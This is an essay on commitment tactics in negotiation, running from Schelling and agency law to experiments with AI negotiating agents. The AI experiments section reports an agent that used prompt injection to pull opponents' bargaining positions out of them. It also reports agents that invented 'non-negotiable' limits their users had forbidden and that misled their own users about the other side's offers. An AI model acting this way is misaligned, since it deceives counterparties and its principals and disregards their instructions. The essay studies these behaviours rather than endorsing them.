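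Schelling made this argument with the same $20,000 house. The buyer is now an agent for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot exceed the authorisation, and the seller knows all this. Arguing with the agent is then pointless, and the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling wrote that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". If the agent were free to go higher, the seller could hold out for $18,000 with some hope of getting it, because that is still a good price for a house worth $20,000.

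The agent's position is strong only because the seller decides last. If the seller has already committed to $19,000, the agent's instructions merely prevent a sale.

Schelling saw the same tactic in public life, though he admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether it is deliberate. Union leaders who persuade their members that the company can afford $2 an hour may be unable to settle for less, and the company then faces a strike that the leaders cannot prevent. American officials negotiating tariffs have a firmer position when Congress has fixed their limits and plainly won't reconvene in time to change them. A messenger carrying an offer is in a similar position if he is too far from home to get new orders before the deadline.

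Limited authority can also protect the representative. Schelling mentions trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, and a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was recorded. Threatening the driver or the instructor gains nothing, because neither can comply.

### What the other side has to know

Schelling argued that such a restriction needlessly gives up flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between principal and agent can work as a commitment when the other side can't see it. He concluded that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

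Suppose the buyer secretly orders the agent to pay no more than 60. The agent tells the seller that 60 is final, but a bluffing agent would say the same, so the secret order doesn't change how the seller behaves. If the seller is going to hold out for 70 anyway, the buyer does better with an agent that gives way. The seller can work this out and so has no reason to expect a firm agent. The result is the same as if the buyer had negotiated in person.

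Katz added that his conditions typically fail in practice. Terms that a principal adopts only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the agent. For example, a company might pay its purchasing staff a bonus for keeping prices below last year's, just to motivate them. A seller who knows that such bonuses are common will expect the staff to resist higher prices, even without seeing their contracts. A widely used shopping agent with a well-known default limit could have a similar effect, even if its maker added the limit only to prevent overspending.

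Sellers also have to consider that a buyer may lie about its representative. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment on this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Proposers could delegate the decision to a third person, or make it themselves and claim to have delegated it, and responders couldn't check. A significant number of proposers lied. A buyer's claim that its agent won't let it concede is therefore weak evidence on its own.

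The limit also needs a plausible reason. Schelling doubted that anyone could commit firmly to a wage of $2.07½, because the other side would ask why it couldn't be $2.02¼. A principle that produces the odd figure, such as a cost-of-living formula, is easier to defend. A buyer's agent that refuses to go above 60 is more convincing if it explains that 60 is the department's approved budget.

### What a final offer costs

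A limit can lose the buyer good deals even if the seller fully believes it, because the buyer has to set it without knowing the seller's cost. Suppose the buyer values a good at 100, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80. Every sale is worthwhile, since the cost is below 100.

As a benchmark, suppose the cost becomes known during the talks and the two sides split the gain. The average cost is 50, so the average gain is also 50, and each side gets 25 on average.

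Now suppose the buyer's agent can make only one offer, p, and can never change it. The seller accepts if its cost is no higher than p. Costs are spread evenly over a range of 60, so the chance of acceptance is (p − 20)/60 for any offer between 20 and 80. The buyer gains 100 − p from each sale and therefore averages

(100 − p)(p − 20)/60.

The two terms in brackets always add up to 80, so their product is largest when each is 40. The best offer is therefore 60, and the buyer averages 40 × 40/60, or about 26.7.

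Two thirds of sellers have costs of 60 or less and accept. Their average cost is 40, so they gain 20 each on average, which comes to about 13.3 across all sellers. The other third, with costs between 60 and 80, refuse. Other offers give these results:

| | Deals that fail | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost comes to light, gain split | none | 25 | 25 |
| Final offer of 50 | one half | 25 | 7.5 |
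| Final offer of 60 | one third | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Final offer of 70 | one sixth | 25 | 20.8 |
| Final offer of 80 | none | 20 | 30 |

Compared with splitting, the best offer leaves the buyer 1.7 better off and the seller 11.7 worse off. The difference of 10 is the value of the lost deals, and the buyer bears part of that loss. When the cost is below 60, the buyer gains 40 instead of an average of 30, but when the cost is above 60, it loses the deal and an average gain of 15. The cost is below 60 twice as often as it is above, so the buyer ends up slightly ahead.

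The buyer can easily lose this advantage. Offering 50 or 70 brings its average gain back to 25, so it has to know the range of costs fairly well. The calculation also assumes that every seller who would profit from a sale accepts. A seller with a cost of 55 gets 5 from an offer of 60 while the buyer gets 40, and might refuse out of resentment or because it thinks the agent is bluffing. If more than one in sixteen of the sellers who would profit refuse, the buyer averages less than 25.

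The comparison also assumes that neither side has an outside option or minds risk, that the buyer's value is certain, and that the two will never deal again. The benchmark overstates the gains from open bargaining, because real sellers hide their costs and real haggling loses some deals. If haggling wasted a tenth of the gain and the two sides split the loss equally, each would average 22.5, and the buyer's advantage from the final offer would grow from 1.7 to 4.2.

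### Who decides after the talks fail

An agent with fixed instructions may still have to go back to its principal if the talks collapse, and the principal can then choose what to do. In *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, Segendorff (1998) showed how much this matters. In his model, two countries negotiate over a shared good, such as lower carbon emissions. Each has one unit of resources to divide between the shared good and a good that only its own citizens enjoy, such as health care. A principal in each country appoints a negotiator from among the citizens, who differ in how much they care about the two goods.

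Under what he called weak delegation, the principals take back control if the talks fail, and each sets her own country's policy. Under strong delegation, the negotiators still set policy if the talks fail, so a principal has a reason to appoint somebody who cares less about emissions than she does. Without a deal, this negotiator will cut emissions less than she would, which leaves the other country worse off, so its negotiator concedes more. A principal gains from doing this if the other does not.

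Segendorff worked out an example with two identical countries whose principals put a weight of 0.2 on the private good. The payoffs have no natural unit, so only their order matters.

| | Negotiator's weight on the private good | Resources spent on the shared good | Payoff to each principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
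| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Weak delegation leaves the principals slightly worse off than negotiating in person, but still better off than if they had never talked. With strong delegation on both sides, they would have done better not to negotiate. In a second essay, Segendorff also let the principals choose how much power to give their negotiators, and they gave them all of it.

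These results concern negotiators who have their own preferences rather than fixed instructions, but the same issue arises with an AI agent's settings. An agent that reports a failed negotiation to its user and waits has roughly the weaker kind of authority. One that can cancel an account or sign with a competitor as soon as the talks fail has the stronger kind, which gives the counterparty more to fear but also means a mistake could hurt the user more.

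Delegating doesn't always lead to such a bad result. Segendorff cites a 1991 paper by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai in which principals can write a wide range of contracts with their agents. With the right contracts, any cooperative outcome can become the only stable one. In Segendorff's model the principals can't adjust their agents' pay, so their only tool is choosing a tougher negotiator.

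### Experiments with human delegates

Face-to-face bargaining between two people works very well in the laboratory, yet real negotiations often seem to break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) proposed in *Bargaining through agents* that this is because real negotiations usually take place between agents. They compared the two arrangements experimentally and found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained. That fits the final-offer calculation, where the committed buyer gains a little while the two sides together lose a lot. But the result doesn't by itself show that fixed instructions caused the inefficiency, since human agents also misunderstand their principals and have interests of their own.

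In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used an ultimatum game to test who gains when either the proposer or the responder uses a delegate. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use one or chose to. The commitment argument can't explain this, because a proposer's offer in an ultimatum game is final even without a delegate. A plausible explanation is that responders are less inclined to punish a harsh offer when it comes through somebody else.

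The result for responders bears more directly on Schelling's argument. In principle, a responder could gain a great deal by sending a delegate with orders to reject anything below, say, half. But when the proposer couldn't observe the delegation, responders with a delegate ended up with a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. In Katz's argument a hidden contract has no effect, but here the hidden delegate left the responder worse off.

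*Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment that found the opposite effect on proposers. When principals had to use agents hired from a competitive market, the agents offered responders significantly more than principals did when making their own proposals. Choy and colleagues concluded that the outcome can depend heavily on the responder's power to reject and on the contract between principal and agent. Sending a representative therefore does not always get a better deal.

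People may also give a program gentler instructions than a hard bargainer would choose. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through a programmed agent. The program kept them from changing course mid-game and reduced the effect of their emotional reactions to the other player. That could help a buyer who makes a firm offer, because a seller who has programmed an agent in advance may be less likely to reject a profitable price in anger. The fairer play also suggests that many users who could send an unyielding agent wouldn't ask it to be greedy.

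### Proving an agent's instructions

A human delegate can show a letter from the board, but the seller still has to judge whether the letter is genuine and whether the delegate will obey it. A buyer using software can prove more by putting the limit in a short program that the seller can read and that blocks any payment above 60. The seller also needs to know that the buyer is running that program. Some processors can produce a signed report that identifies the program they are running. Even then, the seller cannot rule out that the buyer has another bank account or a second agent with a higher limit.

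The buyer could instead give its agent a signed mandate, a digital document that allows the agent to pay up to 60 for this item until noon on Friday. The signature lets the seller check that the buyer issued the document and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the buyer will refuse to pay more than 60, because the buyer can sign another mandate for 90 a minute later.

A third party such as a marketplace can close that gap by registering one mandate for each negotiation, showing it to the seller, and rejecting any replacement until that mandate expires. This comes closest to Schelling's board that can't meet for months, provided both sides have to trade through the marketplace. The seller must then trust the marketplace to keep its rule. Schelling imagined institutions that hold commitments for others and whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A marketplace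 that earns a commission on each completed sale has an incentive to allow renegotiation, because it earns nothing when a negotiation fails.

The mandate should show the buyer's limit of 60 but not the value of 100. Shah and colleagues' model sellers weakened their position by disclosing their true walk-away price, and a mandate that allowed payments up to 100 would weaken this buyer's position in the same way. The limit should also cover the whole cost. Otherwise the seller can accept 60 for the good and charge another 15 for delivery. Schelling noticed this weakness in wage talks, where a union or company that has committed itself to a wage figure can retreat by trading fringe benefits.

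Agents may eventually be able to prove more about themselves. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) expects that advanced AI systems might make credible commitments that people can't. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study the inside of a model, could possibly help. In his model, as in Tennenholtz's games between programs, each agent's procedure can take the other's into account. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

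DiGiovanni's agents can also block themselves from learning about each other's commitments. An agent that isn't yet ready to commit might do this to show that an early demand from the other side won't influence it. He calls this risky because the other side may do the same. A seller's agent that refuses to read the buyer's mandate could ask for 70 in good faith when the buyer's agent can pay only 60.

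### Authority in law

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) begins with the definition of agency in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, an agent has power to affect the principal's legal relations with other people, acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's right of control. That right of control makes ordinary agency a poor commitment device.

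An agent can bind its principal to a contract by acting within the authority the principal gave it. In American law, it can also do so without that authority if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had it. A buyer that secretly limits its agent to 60 might therefore have to honour a contract the agent makes for 75. Showing the seller the limit helps prevent this, because the seller can then hardly claim to have believed that the agent could agree to 75.

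The limit doesn't stop the buyer from agreeing to 75 directly. A principal can ordinarily change or withdraw an agent's authority at any time, or approve an unauthorised deal afterwards. The exceptions are narrow and mainly cover powers that protect somebody else's interest, such as a lender's. So the directors' inability to meet should matter more to the seller in Schelling's story than the agent's lack of authority.

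These rules are difficult to apply directly to software, and Desai and Riedl advise against treating AI agents as if they were human agents. They use agency law to identify problems that designers should prevent, including agents that exceed their authority. Companies have already been held liable for what their software offers, as Air Canada was after its customer-service chatbot promised a price that the airline didn't want to offer.

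Desai and Riedl's preferred safeguards include APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A payment API that rejects anything above 60 will block a payment of 75 even if a seller gets the model to agree to it. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls can be stronger than the legal means of disciplining a human agent. But the limit commits the buyer only if someone else controls the setting.

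### When the seller can reach the principal

Suppose the seller refuses the final offer of 60. If sellers believe the offer is final, the buyer now knows that the cost is between 60 and 80. An offer of 80 would certainly succeed and give the buyer 20 instead of nothing. A seller who can email the buyer will point this out, and the buyer has good reason to overrule its agent.

Sellers with low costs can predict this too. A seller with a cost of 30 would gain 30 by accepting 60 and 50 by waiting for 80. If sellers lose almost nothing by waiting and can always reach the buyer for another offer, they will keep refusing until the price is close to 80. The buyer then gains about 20, less than the 25 it would have averaged by splitting the gain. In this example, the buyer does worse with a commitment it can revoke than by openly splitting the gain.

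Many users will want this kind of access. An agent that asks for approval before it walks away, or alerts its user when a deal is about to fail, can prevent expensive mistakes. But that access also gives the seller a reason to hold out. So does a short commitment, because a mandate that expires at noon on Friday puts little pressure on a seller who can wait until the afternoon.

It would still be useful to let the agent depart from its commitment in some cases, because a rigid offer of 60 loses every deal with a seller whose cost is higher. DiGiovanni mentions software that keeps an agent's basic commitment separate from a rule for when to renegotiate it. The buyer's agent could offer 60 to everyone except sellers who prove from audited accounts that their cost is above 60. If it split the gain with those sellers, all the lost deals would go through. The buyer would average 31.7 and the seller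 18.3, and both would be better off than with the rigid offer.

But that exception is too generous. A seller with a cost of 59 gains 1 from the ordinary offer, while a seller with a proven cost of 61 would gain 19.5, so some sellers would profit by letting their costs rise. The buyer can remove most of that incentive by paying only the proven cost plus a token amount. All the deals still go through, the sellers do slightly better than under the rigid offer, and the buyer's average rises to nearly 36.7.

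## Tests of AI negotiators told to be firm

The buyer who offered 60 and nothing more had a real limit that the seller could check. Most people who send an AI agent to bargain won't arrange anything like that. They will just tell the agent to drive a hard bargain. Several experiments since 2025 give some idea of how well that instruction works.

### Household goods and books

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Each employee had $100 to spend and talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and the employees could not step in or approve anything. The agents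 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later handed over the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In the real one and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the remaining two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Many items sold in more than one copy, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial, since the median price was only $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

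Of the 28 employees who had Haiku as their agent in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A user who tells an agent to be tough may therefore be unable to judge from the deals whether the instruction helped.

One employee told Claude to negotiate hard and start with lowball offers, while another worried about looking like a haggler in front of colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who wanted an aggressive agent. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who wanted one paid $0.56 more than others, a difference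 that was also not statistically significant.

These results don't rule out a useful effect. The p-value for the buyers' $0.56 is 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way. Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as the better model did without this experiment detecting it. The employees also chose their own style, so the aggressive ones may have differed in other ways. For sellers, controlling for the asking price leaves out part of hard bargaining, because setting a high opening price is one way to be firm.

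Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade. They also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could score each result against their real tastes. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

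*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish news site Realtid, reports on a test with 201 participants. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half had orders to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by six times as much.

Even that small advantage may not come from pressure. According to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Part of the 0.02 therefore came from these concessions. Ruthless agents that met only other ruthless agents would have received fewer of them.

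Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their users. From the short chat, an agent could predict which of two books its user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent told to be firm could therefore hold out for the wrong book, which wouldn't help its user.

### What a lawyer would do

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how an agent should represent a client. According to Colliander's summary of the report, two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

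One idea was for the user to sign a document, which Colliander likens to a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. As with the buyer's signed mandate for 60, the user could still sign a more generous one later.

In American practice the client decides whether to settle, so a lawyer's firmness is normally a matter of manner and advice. The other side knows this and discounts it. If AI agents follow the same model, an agent's refusal will carry about as much weight as the user's own willingness to refuse.

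Colliander adds that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with human intermediaries such as American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price. The researchers suggested that agents might need some kind of certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Such a test would address the problem in the book trades more directly than any rule about toughness.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

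Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied negotiating manner on a much larger scale, through a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since superseded. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer, about 120,000 negotiations in all. A separate model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a competitive focus on one's own interest.

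Warm agents reached deals more often than cold agents but got less from the deals they reached. Dominant agents got more from their deals than submissive ones. The lease and job-offer negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. In these negotiations, warm agents earned more overall because their extra deals outweighed the worse terms.

An agent's average gain is the chance of a deal multiplied by the average gain per deal. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent gets its user a gain of 30 in 90% of negotiations, for an average of 27. A harder manner that increases the gain per deal to 33 raises this average only if at least 82% of negotiations end in a deal. Colliander, citing MIT Sloan, writes that warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones, but does not give the terms they got. A user with a good outside option loses little when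 a negotiation fails and can reasonably prefer the harder manner.

People wrote their instructions freely and the scores reflect each set as a whole, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Much of the success of the top two entries came from something other than tone. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that led opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. If an offer fell short of what an opponent had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition.

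The best all-round agent worked out its priorities, its walk-away price and the other side's likely aims before it said anything, and it had safeguards against revealing them. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues took this as support for the old advice to prepare thoroughly.

Prompt injection is also relevant to commitment. An opponent that uses it to extract the buyer's true value of 100 can hold out for a higher price, but if it extracts a genuine, unchangeable limit of 60, it learns only what the buyer wanted it to know.

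### Agents with a user to consult

The agents in these markets and in the competition got their instructions at the start and then worked alone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what changes when a user stays involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a car, the hourly rate for an engineer and the division of camping supplies. In half of the negotiations, one agent could consult a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, before and during the talks, and needed that user's consent to accept a deal. In the other half, neither agent had a user to consult.

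Agents with a user won payouts 13.7% higher on average. The gain was largest in two simple games over money: a sale where only the price was negotiated, and the division of $100. There was no significant gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. A better price for one side leaves the other with less money, so much of the 13.7% probably came at the expense of an agent that had nobody to consult.

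These agents also bargained harder by most measures. They opened with more extreme offers on average, conceded in smaller steps, and made 5.0 offers per negotiation compared with 2.9. Opening offers were most clearly linked to payouts, with a median correlation of 0.39 within each model.

Citing Schelling, Pan and colleagues also looked for what they call commitment tactics, in which a negotiator presents a position as fixed or beyond its power to change. They counted how often an agent turned a user's flexible preference into a firm limit. This happened in 2.92% of runs without a user and 17.35% of runs with one. In one run, the user described a figure as a strong target rather than a hard minimum and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterparty that the figure was "non-negotiable".

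The tactic's median correlation with payout was only 0.08, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation. A correlation can hide a real benefit if agents harden their position mainly when talks are going badly. But a correlation this weak is also what one would expect if the counterparty gives little weight to a claim that any agent can make without risking anything.

The invented limit puts the user at risk for no obvious benefit. If the counterparty believes the agent and can't meet the target, the deal fails, even though the user would have accepted less. The limit is also a bluff, which the user in the example had expressly forbidden, so it fails the working test's requirement that the principal mean the threat.

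Some agents also misled their own users. One pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Agents engaged in misconduct towards their users in 14.3% of runs, ranging from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A user deciding whether to hold firm may therefore be relying on an inaccurate account of the other side's position.

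Pan and colleagues used four of the models to test whether the need for consent explained the higher payouts. A negotiator who must get someone else's approval is in a position like that of Schelling's American officials, whose limits came from Congress. A user raised payouts by 24.0% with the consent step and by about the same amount without it. The gain did depend on what the user said. A user who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain, and one who gave real guidance only at the start produced about half the gain.

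All the users were simulated, and real people may push their agents less, or toward worse behavior. Both agents in each negotiation ran on the same model, so the results don't show whether a stronger model would detect an invented limit more often.

### Better proposals without any threats

A fourth group of researchers, Zhu, Thain and colleagues, found gains from delegation in a game where players couldn't threaten, warn, argue or explain (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026). In the experiment, 243 people played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the trade.

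Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of help from the same Gemini-2.5-Flash model. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

Groups with access to delegates captured about 62% of the possible gain, compared with 54% for groups in an earlier study who had no AI. Advisers and coaches made almost no difference. The delegates' advantage was significant on its own (p = .03) but not after the usual correction for three comparisons (p = .10), so it is suggestive at best.

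The delegates seem to have helped by finding better trades. People in the earlier study favoured cautious, fair-looking one-for-one chip swaps. Delegates proposed larger, more lopsided swaps that left both sides better off, and on average they kept slightly less of the gain than human proposers did. Players in the delegate games who never used a delegate for their own proposals also seemed to benefit, apparently because they received better offers, though this result was also not significant after correction.

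The adviser used the same model as the delegate, but people often edited its suggestions, sending the recommended offer unchanged only 70.6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues think this editing filtered out the best trades, which tended to look odd. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser for another game, compared with 19% for the delegate.

The delegate resembles a committed negotiator in that its user can't change its move. But knowing this didn't help the other players, who could only accept or decline the proposed swap. The lack of a veto appears to have helped because it kept users from replacing a good proposal with a worse one. This is a reason, unrelated to threats, to let an agent act without approval.

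### Firm words with nothing behind them

The experiments restricted the agents to different degrees, and some of the restrictions may have amounted to commitment devices.

*Project Deal* comes closest to testing a binding commitment. Owners couldn't change their instructions once the market opened, so a seller's agent with a minimum price was in much the same position as Schelling's agent whose board can't meet for months. But the agents bargained through ordinary messages, so the other side couldn't verify that minimum. An agent could call $60 its final price whether its owner's minimum was $60 or $30. Most agents were also free to accept prices between the asking price and the minimum, and an instruction to bargain aggressively didn't change that.

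Similarly, participants in the competition submitted their instructions before the final round and could have ordered an agent never to go above a certain price, but opposing agents couldn't have read that order, except perhaps by prompt injection. In the user-presence study, agents could only propose a deal, consult the user or accept. An agent that had called its price non-negotiable could still lower it on the next turn. The chip game gave agents no way to state or enforce a limit. In the book trades, the difference of 0.02 is between results under two sets of instructions, so it measures the effect of asking for ruthlessness.

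These results concern manner, stated firmness and skill. They support the fairly modest advice to spend money on a better model and time on telling it what one wants before worrying about how tough it sounds. They don't show how much the buyer would gain from a limit of 60 that the seller could verify and the buyer couldn't lift. The small effect of firm words isn't evidence against such a limit, because the theory predicts that words will do little without a device to back them up. The experiments with human delegates address the question more closely, but their results conflict, and people have their own motives when they negotiate for someone else.

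### An experiment that would measure commitment

To find the value of being bound, an experimenter has to keep the agent's words the same and change only whether it can go back on them. The buyer from the previous section would do as a test case, with a value of 100 and sellers whose costs, known only to them, are spread evenly from 20 to 80. The experiment needs four versions:

| | What the buyer's agent says | Can it pay more than 60? | Can the seller check? |
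|---|---|---|---|
| Open bargaining | Whatever it likes | Yes | No |
| Stated limit | "60 is final" | Yes | No |
| Hidden limit | "60 is final" | No | No |
| Visible limit | "60 is final" | No | Yes |

A payment program that rejects anything above 60 would enforce the real limits, and in the last version the seller's agent could inspect it. Sellers who can't inspect it should know that only half of the agents making the same statement are bound. Otherwise the result would depend on what those sellers assumed.

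Comparing the stated limit with open bargaining shows what the buyer gains from firm words, which is roughly what the existing studies measure. Comparing the visible limit with the hidden one shows what the buyer gains when the seller knows that the agent is bound. The hidden limit also shows what the buyer loses when the agent is bound but sellers don't believe it, because some sellers will hold out for 70 and lose the sale.

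The experimenter must count every failed negotiation as a gain of zero. If open bargaining splits the gain evenly, the average price is 75, and a comparison of completed deals alone would show the bound buyer paying 15 less. Across all negotiations, the buyer's average advantage is only 1.7, because a third of the sellers refuse. *Project Deal*'s price comparisons also cover only completed sales, although the stronger model also closed more deals there.

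An advantage of 1.7 is small compared with the spread of results, since a bound buyer gains either 40 or nothing. If every agent behaved as the theory predicts, an experimenter would need about 1,200 negotiations in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage. Using the same list of seller costs in each version would reduce that to about 460. Real agents are less predictable and would require more negotiations, but Pan and colleagues completed 11,200 runs, so experiments of the necessary size are feasible.

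Further versions could change one condition at a time. Setting the limit at 50 and at 70 would test the prediction that the advantage disappears when the buyer misjudges the range of costs. Another version would let a seller who has refused 60 write to the buyer, who could then raise the limit. In theory, being able to raise the limit should leave the buyer worse off than open bargaining would.

Another useful test would pair buyers who have weak agents with sellers who have strong ones. In *Project Deal*, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. A program that blocks payments above 60 works equally well whichever model negotiates, so a visible limit might help the user of a weak model more. But it might only cause more breakdowns if a weak agent is worse at explaining the limit to the seller.

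Some of the sellers should be people playing for real money, because a person may resent a small profit and refuse it where a model would accept. One such refusal in every sixteen profitable sales would erase the buyer's advantage over an even split.

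## Penalty clauses and forfeited deposits

Businesses commonly back their promises with a contract clause that fixes in advance what a party must pay if it breaks the agreement. The party making the promise may want this clause as much as the party receiving it, because people more readily believe a promise that would be expensive to break.

### One delivery and two offers

Suppose a seller has a machine part in stock and agrees to deliver it to a buyer for 30, payable on delivery. The part is worth 60 to the buyer, so a breach would cost the buyer 30. Before the delivery date, an outsider offers the seller the full amount the part is worth to the outsider. The seller then compares the 30 it would get for delivering with the outsider's offer minus whatever it would owe the buyer for the breach.

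| Sum payable for breach | Outsider offers 50 | Outsider offers 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outsider gets the part (seller 50, buyer 0) | Outsider gets the part (seller 70, buyer 0) |
| 30 | Buyer gets the part (seller 30, buyer 30) | Outsider gets the part (seller 40, buyer 30) |
| 100 | Buyer gets the part (seller 30, buyer 30) | Buyer gets the part (seller 30, buyer 30) |

With no remedy, the seller breaks its promise for any offer above 30. If the offer is 50, the part goes to somebody who values it less than the buyer does, and 10 in value is lost. A stipulated sum of 30 raises the seller's threshold to 60, the value of the part to the buyer, so the part goes to whoever values it more. With a sum of 100, the seller would turn down anything below 130. Turning down 50 is the right decision, but turning down 70 loses 10 in value.

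The two sides can avoid these losses by renegotiating. When the outsider offers 70, a seller facing the penalty of 100 can pay the buyer to release it. The buyer wants at least the 30 it would gain from delivery, and the seller will pay at most 40, the extra it would get by selling to the outsider instead of the buyer. If they settle on 35, the outsider gets the part and the buyer and seller are each 5 better off. Without any remedy, the buyer could outbid the outsider's 50, but it would then pay over 50 for a part it had been promised for 30. Software agents could agree on such changes in seconds, but an agent that can't change the contract loses the 10.

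The seller has its own reason to want a clause when the buyer must prepare for the delivery. Suppose the preparation costs 20, and there is an even chance that an outsider will turn up and offer 50. If breach is free, the buyer gets the part only half the time. Its average gain of 15 doesn't cover the preparation, so it won't sign. The seller then has only an even chance of selling for 50, worth 25. With a stipulated sum of 30, the seller will deliver even if the outsider turns up, so the buyer signs and the seller gets 30. Any sum above 20 would have the same effect here, so raising it to 100 would add nothing.

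A larger sum can be useful if the buyer might never collect it. If the seller thinks it has only a 50% chance of having to pay, a clause for 30 costs it 15 on average, and an offer of 50 is tempting again. The clause would have to specify 60 to deter the seller as much as a guaranteed payment of 30.

### How large a sum the courts allow

A clause strengthens a promise only to the extent that courts will enforce it, and courts in the United States and England refuse to enforce some clauses as penalties. *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co* (Posner, 1985) shows both the appeal of these clauses and the objection to them. Carborundum made an abrasive powder and hired Lake River to bag it. Lake River had to buy an $89,000 bagging system, so it insisted that Carborundum ship at least 22,500 tons over three years or pay for the shortfall at the full bagging rate. Demand for steel collapsed, and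 Carborundum shipped only 12,000 tons. Under the clause, it owed $241,000.

Posner, an appeals judge known for applying economics to law, thought the clause had made Carborundum's promise more credible. He also gave the standard argument against penalties. If a breach earns one side $20,000 and costs the other $12,000, the side that breaches can pay full compensation and keep $8,000, but a penalty of $25,000 prevents the breach and the gain. He found this argument incomplete, because companies can weigh that risk themselves before they sign, and he called the refusal to enforce penalties paternalistic at best.

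Posner nevertheless struck the clause down, because Illinois law required him to. The formula ignored the costs Lake River would save by not doing the work. If Carborundum had pulled out the day after Lake River bought the bagging system, Lake River would have gained $444,000, against the $107,000 profit it expected from the whole contract. When the breach actually came, its expected total was $260,000. Lake River could still claim its actual losses.

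Lake River had also tried to force payment by keeping 500 tons of Carborundum's powder, worth $269,000. The court found that Lake River had no right to keep the powder, since Carborundum had paid for all the bagging done so far. The threat fails the first condition of the working test, which is that the principal must be entitled to do what it threatens. An AI agent that controls a customer's goods, data or account could easily make the same mistake.

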